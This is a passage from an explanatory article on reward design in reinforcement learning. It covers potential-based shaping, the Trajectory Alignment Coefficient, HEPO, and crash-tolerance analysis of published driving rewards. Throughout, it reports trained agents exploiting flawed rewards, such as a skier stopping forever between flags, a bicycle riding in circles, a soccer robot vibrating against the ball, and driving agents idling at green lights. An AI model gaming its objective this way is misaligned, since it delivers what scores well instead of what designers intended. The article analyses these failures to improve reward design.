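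Booth and colleagues measured how common this is in a small grid world named Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with a probability of 10 percent at each step. Its aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They compared 5,196 such rewards under different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. They ranked the rewards by how well the trained agents did, and the rankings from different set-ups were largely uncorrelated.

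With a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, standing still forever in the example above would lose 35,000 points under the first Skiing reward, while skiing on would lose about 19,800. The agent should then ski on, and a designer using that setting might never have discovered the fault. Delfosse and colleagues tested the repaired reward with one algorithm and one discount factor, so its success may also depend on those choices.

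Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the grid world. They found that 68 percent of the experts overfit their reward, and 53 percent chose a reward that did not encode the task, meaning that the policy with the highest return was not the one they wanted. Booth and colleagues traced part of the problem to the experts' tendency to judge how good each single situation was, whereas a learning algorithm adds the rewards up.

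An expert might give a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for not being hungry. This ranks the states sensibly, but the best policy under it is never to eat. An agent that stays at the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty earns about 0.64 per step. One that eats until it is thirsty, then walks six squares to the water and back, earns little more than 0.4 because the walks lower its average. The first Skiing reward has the same flaw, since it is good for the agent to be between the flags at any one moment but not to stay there.

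Language models can now write a reward, train an agent on it and revise it in repeated rounds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods for doing this and finds that additional rounds help less and less. It suggests this is probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Adjusting weights would have helped little in Skiing, where the reward needed a term for moving on.

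A policy can score well on the same benchmark and still behave badly. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both had co-written the paper. Two scripted policies are stronger evidence, because they earned a comparable reward by hopping while facing backward or by rocking in place.

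### Checking a reward before training

A designer can also test a reward on recorded behavior, without training an agent first. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of runs and says which is better. The reward ranks the same pairs by their return, and the coefficient measures the agreement:

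$$\sigma_{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and *Q* is the number on which they disagree. *X*₀ is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only by the person. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. In the researchers' example, a driving reward ranks a 10 percent risk of a crash above staying parked. One of the six pairs is therefore wrong, and the result is 0.67.

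Applied to the first Skiing reward, with the invented numbers from above and a skier who misses most gates losing 85 points per step, the measure gives a clear warning:

| Run | Steps | Discounted return | Rank by reward | Rank by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every gate | 400 | −5,900 | 2 | 1 |
| Goes straight down, misses most gates | 300 | −8,100 | 3 | 2 |
| Stops between the first flags | No end | −3,500 | 1 | 3 |

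The person's ranking matches the reward's on one pair and differs on two, so the coefficient is −0.33. The designer would know that something is wrong before training an agent. But this works only if the recordings include a skier who stops between the flags, and Delfosse and colleagues learned of that behavior from a trained agent. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied runs from agents partly trained on different rewards, which makes the recordings more likely to include such unexpected behavior. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from 12 runs correlated highly with those from 1,200.

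An agent can fail to learn from a reward that has a high coefficient. Suppose the first skier passes 20 gates and the second passes 3. Under the game's own reward, with 500 points per gate, the discounted returns are about −310, −400 and −500. These are in the right order, so the coefficient is 1, yet agents trained on that reward did worse than random play on average. Potential-based shaping also leaves the coefficient unchanged, provided that the runs in each pair share the same distribution of starting states. This is useful for judging which behavior a reward favors, but it means that the coefficient cannot be used to distinguish a helpful shaping term from a useless one.

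Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient by asking 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They chose correctly 65 percent of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93 percent when they also saw the coefficient, and 95 percent when a plot of the rankings was added. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's true performance measure, so it was more reliable than a person's judgment would usually be.

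Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. All 11 could see the returns of the recorded runs, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for agents trained on the other five participants' rewards. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

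Seeing the coefficient only slightly reduced the participants' work. Those who saw it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others. The researchers therefore developed a smooth version of the coefficient that an algorithm can maximize directly to learn a reward from the comparisons. In three simulated tasks, including Lunar Lander, the learned rewards matched or outperformed those from the standard training method.

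In the study with practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues assumed that the eight given features were enough to describe the task. The designers of the first Skiing reward did not have that advantage. They would have learned from a coefficient of −0.33 that the reward was wrong, but would still have had to work out that it lacked a term for speed.

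## A bicycle and a soccer robot: when an added term changes the best policy

The first Skiing reward made stopping the best policy. In two failures from the 1990s, the agents instead kept moving without making progress, because the added reward term rewarded a move in one direction but did not penalize the move back.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 meters away. Randløv (1998) describes the balancing task in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish magazine article. The agent observed the lean of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. Its only reward was a penalty for falling, and on average it fell about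 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

An untrained agent would almost never reach a distant goal by chance, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding toward it, with no penalty for riding away. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the agent riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, which the added reward did in fact encourage.

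On a circle with a radius of 20 meters, each lap brings the bicycle about 40 meters closer to a distant goal and then takes it 40 meters back. If the reward was proportional to the meters gained, 25 laps earned as much as the whole trip. But a lap is about 126 meters long, so circling earned only a third as much per meter as riding straight. An agent could have earned more by riding almost to the goal and circling there, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the bicycle as doing this. The real agent probably settled for circling near the start because circles were easy to ride and earned enough reward.

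In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell reported the case of a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball. As *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* retells it, the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the agent repeatedly makes and breaks contact with the ball and earns a reward each time contact begins.

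Both rewards used sensible relations, since a cyclist has to get closer to the goal to reach it and a good soccer player has to touch the ball. The designers' mistake was to reward a change without penalizing its reversal.

### A loop between two states

A small example shows how much such a mistake can be worth. An agent starts at a place called "far" and can move to a place called "near". From there it can go back or step to the goal, which pays 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99. A designer adds +1 for every move from far to near and nothing for the move back. An agent that shuttles between the two places forever then earns

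$$1+0.99^2+0.99^4+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.99^2}\approx 50.3$$

Going straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so the best policy is never to arrive.

Without discounting, no goal reward would be large enough to outweigh stepping back and forth indefinitely. In Klassen's example, every step gives a reward of -1, each step in the right direction adds 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. An agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and then back, so if it repeats this for long enough, it will collect more than 100.

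Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy was to give each state a score, its potential Φ, and to make the added reward depend only on the potentials before and after a step:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* the action, *s′* the next state and γ the discount factor. Let near have a potential of 1, and far and the goal a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, moving from far to near now adds 0.99 to the reward, and moving back subtracts 1. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.99, and the added rewards from each round trip sum to zero.

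| Added reward | Far to near | Near to far | Shuttling forever | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Pay for approaching only | +1 | 0 | 50.3 | 10.9 |
| Plain change in potential | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 9.91 |
| Potential-based | +0.99 | −1 | 0 | 9.9 |

The last two rows include a charge of 1 for the step from near to the goal, where the potential falls back to 0.

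### Why the best policy stays the same

The theorem holds for any fixed potential, however badly chosen: adding *F* to the environment reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. To see why, write down what the agent receives from *F* at each step, with the usual discount:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{step 0:}\quad & \gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\\
\text{step 1:}\quad & \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\\
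\text{step 2:}\quad & \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)
\end{aligned}$$

The positive part of each line cancels the negative part of the next. After *T* steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential has upper and lower limits, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as *T* grows, and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence the potential of its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen instead proves the theorem from the equation that relates a state's value to the values of its successors, and points out that near-best policies also remain near-best.

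The theorem's proof suggests a good potential, though the theorem itself doesn't help a designer choose one. If Φ(s) equals the return that the best policy would earn from *s*, a mistake shows up in the reward immediately. Klassen describes a grid world where every step has a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80 percent of the time. A reasonable estimate of the number of steps left is the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. With the negative of this estimate as the potential, a step toward the goal has a reward of 0.25 and a step away has a reward of −2.25. Under the original reward, both have a reward of −1.

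*Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) describes potentials as both necessary and sufficient for preserving the best policy. The cancellation shows that they are sufficient. They are necessary only if the guarantee must hold in every environment, because any added reward of a different form changes the best policy in some environment.

Other added rewards may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular environment. If the reward for approaching is only 0.1 in the two-state example, shuttling yields about 5 and going straight to the goal yields about 10, so going straight is still best. If the reward at the goal were 1 instead of 10, the same 0.1 would make shuttling better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the changes that preserve the best policies of a given task. Using that result to check a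 new term generally requires knowing the best policies, and a designer who already knew them would have less need to train an agent to find them.

### Where the three Atari rewards stand

None of the expert rewards that Delfosse and colleagues wrote for Pong, Kangaroo and Skiing has exactly the potential-based form.

Their Pong reward, which penalizes distance from the ball at every step, is the furthest from potential-based shaping. With a weight of −0.01 per pixel, staying 30 pixels from the ball forever gives a total penalty of 30, while moving to within 10 pixels and staying there gives little more than 10. Potential-based shaping would give both behaviors the same total. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this reward or the first Skiing reward, which also penalized distance at every step.

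A designer could use the same distance as a potential, Φ = −0.01 × distance. Moving from 30 pixels to 28 would then earn 0.023, moving to 32 would lose 0.017, and even staying at 30 would earn 0.003 per step. The reward for staying could mislead an agent early in training, but it doesn't change the best policy, because the added term gives the same discounted total of 0.3 from 30 pixels whatever the agent does.

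The Kangaroo code is closer to the required form, since it rewards changes of position. If each pair of neighboring floors has only one connection, these changes add up to progress along a single route, which a potential could represent, from 0 at the start to about 329 on the top floor. But the code leaves out the discount factor and takes nothing back when the player crashes. Leaving out the discount factor is worth only 0.5 in the two-state loop, but it matters more when the potentials are large. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewarding the plain change in potential is the same as potential-based shaping plus 1 percent of the next state's potential at every step. Over a long episode, the discounted total of this extra reward can approach the highest potential, more than 300 points in Kangaroo.

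The version of the repaired Skiing reward that uses changes in distance to the flags plus downhill speed also lacks the discount factor. Downhill speed summed over a run equals the length of the slope, which is the same for every finished run, so the speed term favors faster finished runs only with discounting.

An added speed term can change which of two Skiing runs scores higher. Suppose the slope is 1,200 pixels long and both runs from the Skiing example finish it, the careful one passing all 20 gates in 400 steps and the fast one passing 3 gates in 300. Under the game's own reward, the careful run is about 90 points ahead. A speed term with a weight of 1 adds about 295 points to the careful run and 380 to the fast one, which cuts the lead to about 5. Because the formula is missing brackets, it can also be read as counting speed once for each flag, and the fast run then finishes about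 80 points ahead. These figures assume that the distance terms cancel over the run.

A potential-based reward would have been the safer choice in Pong and Skiing, where the added reward only had to speed up learning. In Kangaroo it could have helped only if the agents had merely failed to discover the rescue. It would have rewarded the agent on the way up and subtracted the same discounted amount at the end, so by the earlier estimate the climb would still be worth about 140 points and fighting about 300. A reward meant to correct a wrong objective has to change how the policies rank. It therefore cannot have the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides, and the designer has to check by other means what else it changes.

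The same issue arises in medicine. *medR* (2026), a paper on learning treatment decisions from clinical data, notes that preserving the best policy makes sense only if the original reward already defines ideal behavior. Its original reward is based on whether patients die, which gives little information about their health during treatment. The paper therefore keeps potentials as indicators of a patient's health but uses them to redesign the reward.

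### Episode endings and finite training

The cancellation leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) when an episode ends after *T* steps. To remove this remainder, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires every state in which an episode can end to have a potential of zero. Suppose near has a potential of 12 in the two-state example, and the agent can end the episode there by falling over. Moving to near earns 11.88. If the code subtracts nothing for the fall, the agent keeps all 11.88, which is more than the total of 9.9 it would get for reaching the goal. Subtracting 12 for the fall brings the discounted total back to zero. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also warns that an agent's influence over its final state can break the guarantee.

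A larger limitation is that the theorem concerns the best policy, while training stops long before an agent is certain to find it. A potential can speed up learning, slow it down or make no difference. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as adding the potentials to the agent's initial value estimates. Shaping therefore gives the agent a better or worse first guess, which later experience can override.

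Even this benefit may be small with PPO, the algorithm Delfosse and colleagues used. PPO usually evaluates an action by the rewards over many following steps. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that the intermediate shaping terms then cancel out. This cancellation protects the best policy, but it also removes much of the step-by-step guidance the designer wanted to give.

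*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested PPO with the best possible potential in a simulated game between a broker and a trader. The game has a known mathematical solution, so the potential could equal the true value of each state. The shaped reward penalized each action, on average, by the square of its distance from the best one. The experiment used five pairs of networks, with one network in each pair trained with shaping and the other without it. Both networks in a pair had the same starting weights and market data. Shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, but the 95 percent interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and only three of the five pairs improved. Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain, but even a perfect potential did not reliably lead the agent to the known solution.

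Shaping can also make learning worse. *RECREG* (2026) tested it in a grid world with safety rules. An automatically constructed potential made the paper's own method slightly unstable, and the agent learned a suboptimal policy. With another learning algorithm, the agent settled into the safest possible behavior and earned no reward. A different shaping method based on cycles improved both algorithms.

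Some recent methods learn the potential during training. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) used the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential and reported faster training across the Atari games. The paper also describes the risk of a feedback loop, because the agent learns this estimate from rewards that the estimate has already shaped. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of attempts at the same task and uses differences between these potentials to evaluate individual steps by multi-turn agents. With these methods, nobody has to write the potential by hand, but a potential learned from the environment reward cannot reveal that this reward is wrong.

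### Requiring improvement instead of invariance

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, argue that preserving the best policy is the wrong aim when training is limited. They first presented their alternative, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They call the hand-written reward a heuristic. HEPO trains a policy on the environment reward and the heuristic together, and requires it to earn at least as much environment reward as a policy trained on the heuristic alone:

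$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)+H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_H)$$

*J* is the return from the environment reward, *H* is the return from the heuristic, and π_H is the policy trained only on the heuristic. To enforce the constraint, HEPO multiplies the environment reward by 1 + α, where α is at least zero. HEPO raises α when the main policy earns less environment reward than π_H and lowers it when the main policy earns more, so designers don't have to tune a fixed weight for each task. The two policies train at the same time. Each collects half of the data, and both learn from all of it.

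Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robotics tasks, with five training runs for each method and task. The tasks included walking, flying a helicopter and handling objects, and each had a carefully engineered heuristic. Depending on the task, the environment reward was either the robot's progress or 1 for reaching the goal. They rescaled the results so that random behavior scores 0 and the policy trained on the heuristic alone scores 1, then averaged the middle half of the runs. Because of this trimming, the heuristic-only policy scores 0.98 instead of 1.

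| Training method | Normalized return |
|---|---|
| Environment reward only | 0.17 |
| Heuristic only | 0.98 |
| Weighted sum of both | 0.84 |
| HuRL, which adjusts the heuristic's share during training | 0.70 |
| EIPO, which requires the policy to beat one trained on the environment reward alone | 0.27 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.02 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

HEPO had a 62 percent chance of beating the heuristic-only policy on a given task, a modest but statistically significant advantage over heuristics that experts had already tuned.

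Lee and colleagues conclude from the 0.02 that the guarantee of an unchanged best policy "rarely holds in practice". The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover what an agent learns in a limited time. In the conference version, they say more accurately that the guarantee ensures the best policy only with infinite data.

The comparison also put potential-based shaping at a disadvantage, because the researchers used the value of the heuristic as the potential. A good potential estimates how much reward is still to come, but these heuristics were written to reward single steps, and at least one included a penalty on the robot's actions. The experiment shows that turning an existing reward into a potential can work very badly, but the researchers did not test a potential designed for the purpose.

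In a second experiment, twelve graduate students wrote heuristic rewards for a robot arm that has to open a cabinet. Half revised their heuristics while training with HEPO and half while training with PPO. Lee and colleagues then trained agents on all twelve final heuristics with both methods. On a scale where PPO with the original expert heuristic scores 1, PPO with the students' heuristics alone averaged 0.44 and HEPO averaged 0.94. HEPO scored higher on nine of the twelve, though on one of those nine it scored only 0.07 to PPO's 0. Even with plain PPO, five of the students' heuristics scored higher than the expert one, between 1.49 and 1.62, so the low average comes from the other seven.

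Some of those seven had poorly chosen weights. One student gave the action penalty a weight of 1 instead of the original 7.5. With this heuristic, PPO scored 0.30 and HEPO scored 1.68. Two other students gave the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. The printed formulas for Pong and Skiing contain the same sign error. Both methods scored 0 with these two students' heuristics.

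The constraint offers little protection against a reward term with the wrong sign. A policy trained only on a bad heuristic never opens the cabinet, so any other policy that never opens it also satisfies the constraint. HEPO's constraint would not have fixed the first Skiing reward either. A skier trained only on the distances to the flags would stop between them, and a second skier who also stopped there would satisfy the constraint because its game score would be no worse. α could then fall to zero, leaving the sum of rewards under which stopping was best.

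In tests, Lee and colleagues found that replacing the heuristic-only policy with one trained only on the environment reward made the results notably worse, because the replacement usually performed badly and was easy to outperform. They also acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy, and that training two policies takes a lot of memory for large models.

HEPO also measures success by the environment reward, so it is a poor fit for an ill-defined objective. If fighting in Kangaroo earns more points than climbing, an agent that stays on the bottom floor easily meets the constraint. An agent that climbed but scored too little would violate it, and HEPO would then give the score more weight.

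## Driving: how large each penalty should be

HEPO and potential-based shaping both rely on an environment reward that already ranks policies correctly. Driving on public roads has no such reward, so the designer has to write all of it, usually as a weighted sum of terms for progress, speed, comfort and collisions. The weights determine the trade-offs between them.

### Weights as exchange rates

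The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between two concepts. If each kilometer adds 1 to the reward and each collision subtracts 100, the agent gains from any change in its driving that adds more than 100 kilometers per additional collision. In the Pong example, the exchange rate made following the ball worth as much as twelve points.

A weighted sum trades collisions against distance at a constant rate. The tenth collision cancels the reward for 100 kilometers of driving, just as the first does. Doubling both weights does not change the best policy.

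The total reward an agent loses by crashing also depends on the other reward terms. If a crash ends a 10-kilometer trip halfway, the agent also misses the reward for the remaining 5 kilometers, so it loses 105 instead of 100. A penalty for elapsed time reduces this loss because, like the distance penalty in Pong, it favors ending the episode early. A designer therefore can't determine the accepted crash rate from the collision weight alone.

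### Eight checks on published rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers behind them to fill gaps in the descriptions. They propose eight checks for designers to apply to a reward. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

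| Check | What to look for | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that they do no harm | At least 13 of 19 publications used shaping |
| Preference order | Two trips that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which the reward still favors driving | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
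| Loopholes | Unwanted behavior that earns reward | No blatant cases, but one racing car stayed in the center of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that no term measures | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Collision damage and repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until one agent behaves well | All 8 research groups that described their process |
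| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, step length or ending condition | 9 of 10 publications |

Many of the shaping terms reward habits that are usually good. For instance, one reward penalizes every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A term for an outcome can also conflict with safety, since a reward for saving fuel discourages accelerating out of danger. But with the right weights, using more fuel to avoid a crash raises the total value of the trip. A lane-change penalty has no correct weight, because nobody wants fewer lane changes for their own sake.

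### The crash rate a reward accepts

Knox and colleagues tested preference order by comparing two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They assume that any reasonable group of people would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards they could do the calculation for gave the trip with the crash a higher return. One of the seven came from a racing video game, which they say should not be held to real-world safety standards.

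The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives 1 point per meter of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimeter of progress. On a 1-kilometer route, an agent that crashes halfway earns about 501 points, one that stays parked earns 0, and one that completes the trip earns 1,003. The agent's only reason to avoid crashing is that a crash prevents it from earning the other 500 points.

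For the two rewards that preferred the parked car, the researchers calculated how much risk would make driving and parking equally attractive. Let *G* be the return of a trip and *p* the probability of success. The reward is indifferent when

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

At that point there are *p*/(1 − *p*) successful trips for every crash, and each crash adds another half trip. The distance per collision is therefore

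$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)\times\text{length of the trip}$$

Applied to the reward of 1 per kilometer and −100 per collision, this gives exactly the 100 kilometers expected from the weights. The two published rewards are far more tolerant of crashes:

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | *p* | Kilometers per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, 10 km trip | −95 | 0 | 10 | 0.905 | 100 |
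| Driving through a crowd (2019), 40 m trip | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 0.962 | 1.02 |
| Turning at an intersection (2018), 20 m trip | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.835 | 0.11 |

(For the crowd reward, the appendix prints −515.71 as the return of the crash. The reward's formula gives −2,342, and only that figure leads to the published 1.02 kilometers.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often 16- and 17-year-old Americans crash when driving drunk. A car that crashes about 2,000 times as often would be acceptable under the crowd reward, which implies that drunk teenagers drive roughly 2,000 kilometers per collision. Knox and colleagues assumed that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so sober teenagers would drive about 75,000 kilometers per collision.

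These estimates depend on the assumed trip length, the absence of discounting and the penalty for standing still. In the crowd reward, a parked car loses 1 point per second until a 120-second limit. Reducing the limit to 60 seconds, with the same collision penalty, changes the result from 1.02 to 3.2 kilometers per collision. If parking had no penalty, the agent would do best never to drive, because even a successful trip loses 31 points. The time limit therefore affects the accepted crash rate as much as the collision weight does, but no plausible limit would close a gap of 2,000.

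To match the drunk teenager, the crowd reward's collision penalty would have to rise from about 2,300 to about 4.4 million. An untrained agent that crashes constantly would then learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest either starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well or raising the collision weight from a small value to its true value as the agent improves. Both approaches make learning possible while keeping the final reward strict.

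They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without separate weights. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. By that standard, adding a one-in-a-million risk of a death costs $11.60, which a designer can compare with the price of fuel or a passenger's time. Setting the dollar values still requires judgment, but people outside the project can check them. Some outcomes are hard to price, such as the fear a passenger feels when a car brakes late but safely.

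### Gran Turismo Sophy and its separate collision terms

Hand-chosen weights can also work very well. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe GT Sophy, an agent that races in the realistic PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. They call its reward a "hand-tuned linear combination" of these terms:

| Term | What it measures |
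|---|---|
| Course progress | Meters gained along the center line, counted only while the car is on the course |
| Off-course penalty | Time off the course, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Tire-slip penalty | How much the tires slip in a direction other than the one they point in |
| Passing bonus | Ground gained on nearby opponents, negative when the agent loses ground |
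| Any-collision penalty | A fixed amount for contact with another car, whoever is at fault |
| Rear-end penalty | The square of the difference in velocity when the agent hits a car in front |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | A further fixed amount for collisions that are probably the agent's fault |

An agent rewarded only for progress learned to drive fast but not to win. Behind a fast opponent, it followed and collected progress reward without risking a collision. The passing bonus fixed this. It also subtracts as much for losing a position as it adds for gaining one, so the agent can't build up reward by repeatedly losing and regaining a position, the kind of loop that the circling bicycle exploited.

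Penalties for contact between cars were harder to set. Racing rules tolerate some bumps, and human stewards judge from context who deserves a penalty. The game gave the agent only a signal that two cars had touched. Wurman and colleagues first tried to penalize the agent according to blame, but the more precisely they modeled blame, the more aggressive stewards and test drivers judged the agents to be. They therefore penalized every collision and added extra penalties for the worst kinds. A bump from behind can easily make an opponent lose control, so its penalty grows with the square of the difference in speed.

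Even this was not enough on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks. When the researchers raised the penalty for any collision, the agent became very timid. A single weight penalizes every contact equally, so a penalty high enough to stop reckless moves also discourages close racing, where contact is sometimes unavoidable. The unsporting-collision penalty let the researchers penalize avoidable contact more heavily without raising the penalty for all contact. It applies to rear-ending or sideswiping an opponent on a straight, and to collisions in a curve unless an opponent hit the agent from behind.

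Removing parts of the collision penalties made the agent notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged its driving much too unsportsmanlike. In solo driving, removing the off-course penalty reduced the share of laps within the track limits from 98 to 90 percent. It also slowed the average best lap from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, so the penalty apparently helped the agent learn to drive fast as well as stay within the limits.

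In July 2021, four GT Sophy cars raced against four of the world's best players and lost by 86 points to 70. In October they won the rematch by 104 to 52. Between the two events, the researchers changed the rewards only slightly, but they also enlarged the network and improved the training and the practice opponents, so the reward alone does not explain the turnaround. At Sarthe in October, GT Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

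The final driving behavior depended on human selection as well as on the weights. Training produced thousands of saved policies, and a committee chose among them using race results, collision figures, videos and test drivers' opinions. One set of weights evidently did not suit the whole race at Sarthe, where the team used one policy for the crowded start and switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 meters. The designers had tried many versions of the reward to find an acceptable policy for the start.

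Later agents for the game kept the weighted sum. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) follows Wurman and colleagues' design but adds penalties for abrupt and inconsistent steering. It compares its agent's solo laps with those of more than 130,000 players. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) reports an agent that matches or beats GT Sophy in races but spends more time in collisions than the human champion. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the terms and choose the weights, and used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to discard unpromising rewards before training. The resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy on one track with one car.

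### CaRL: multiplying instead of adding

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CaRL* that adding many terms to a reward can hold back learning. Their main comparison is with Roach, a driving agent for CARLA. Its reward adds terms for being close to a desired speed, position and orientation that hand-written rules compute.

Some agents trained on Roach's reward learned to wait at green lights. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward, and in CARLA the lights are red much longer than they are green. Knox and colleagues describe a similar reward in which the speed term is 1 minus the speed error divided by 40 km/h. If a light is red 80 percent of the time and the desired speed on green is 30 km/h, a car that never moves earns 1 on red and 0.25 on green, an average of 0.85 per step. Perfect driving would earn 1, but an agent early in training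 that drives off risks a crash that ends the episode. Most of the Roach agents eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but they still approached them unusually slowly.

CaRL gives reward only for completing the route:

$$r_t=RC_t\times\prod_i p_{i,t}-T$$

*RC* is the percentage of the route completed in the current step, so a whole trip yields at most 100. Each factor *p* is 1 when the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 when it does not. A collision or another major infraction ends the episode, so the agent loses the reward it could still have earned. *T* is an additional penalty of 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 otherwise.

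Multiplication makes the value of progress depend on how the car drives. Suppose a beginner completes 20 percent of the route in 100 steps and drives uncomfortably in every one. In a weighted sum with a penalty of 0.5 per uncomfortable step, the beginner earns 20 − 50 = −30, which is worse than staying parked. If discomfort instead multiplies the reward for progress by 0.5, the beginner earns 10, while a comfortable driver would earn 20 for the same distance. The factor discourages uncomfortable driving without making progress worse than standing still. A factor of zero would remove the reward for progress, so Jaeger and colleagues advise against it for rules that a beginner cannot avoid breaking.

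### How the two kinds of reward compare

The comparison depends on the size of the mini-batch, which is the number of recorded steps the algorithm uses for each update. The driving score in the table is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for infractions. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
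|---|---|---|
| Roach's weighted sum | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The detailed hints in Roach's reward helped when mini-batches were small. With large mini-batches, its agents got stuck standing still on many routes, and standing still earned good rewards for position and orientation. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches smooth the updates and make it harder to escape a policy like this.

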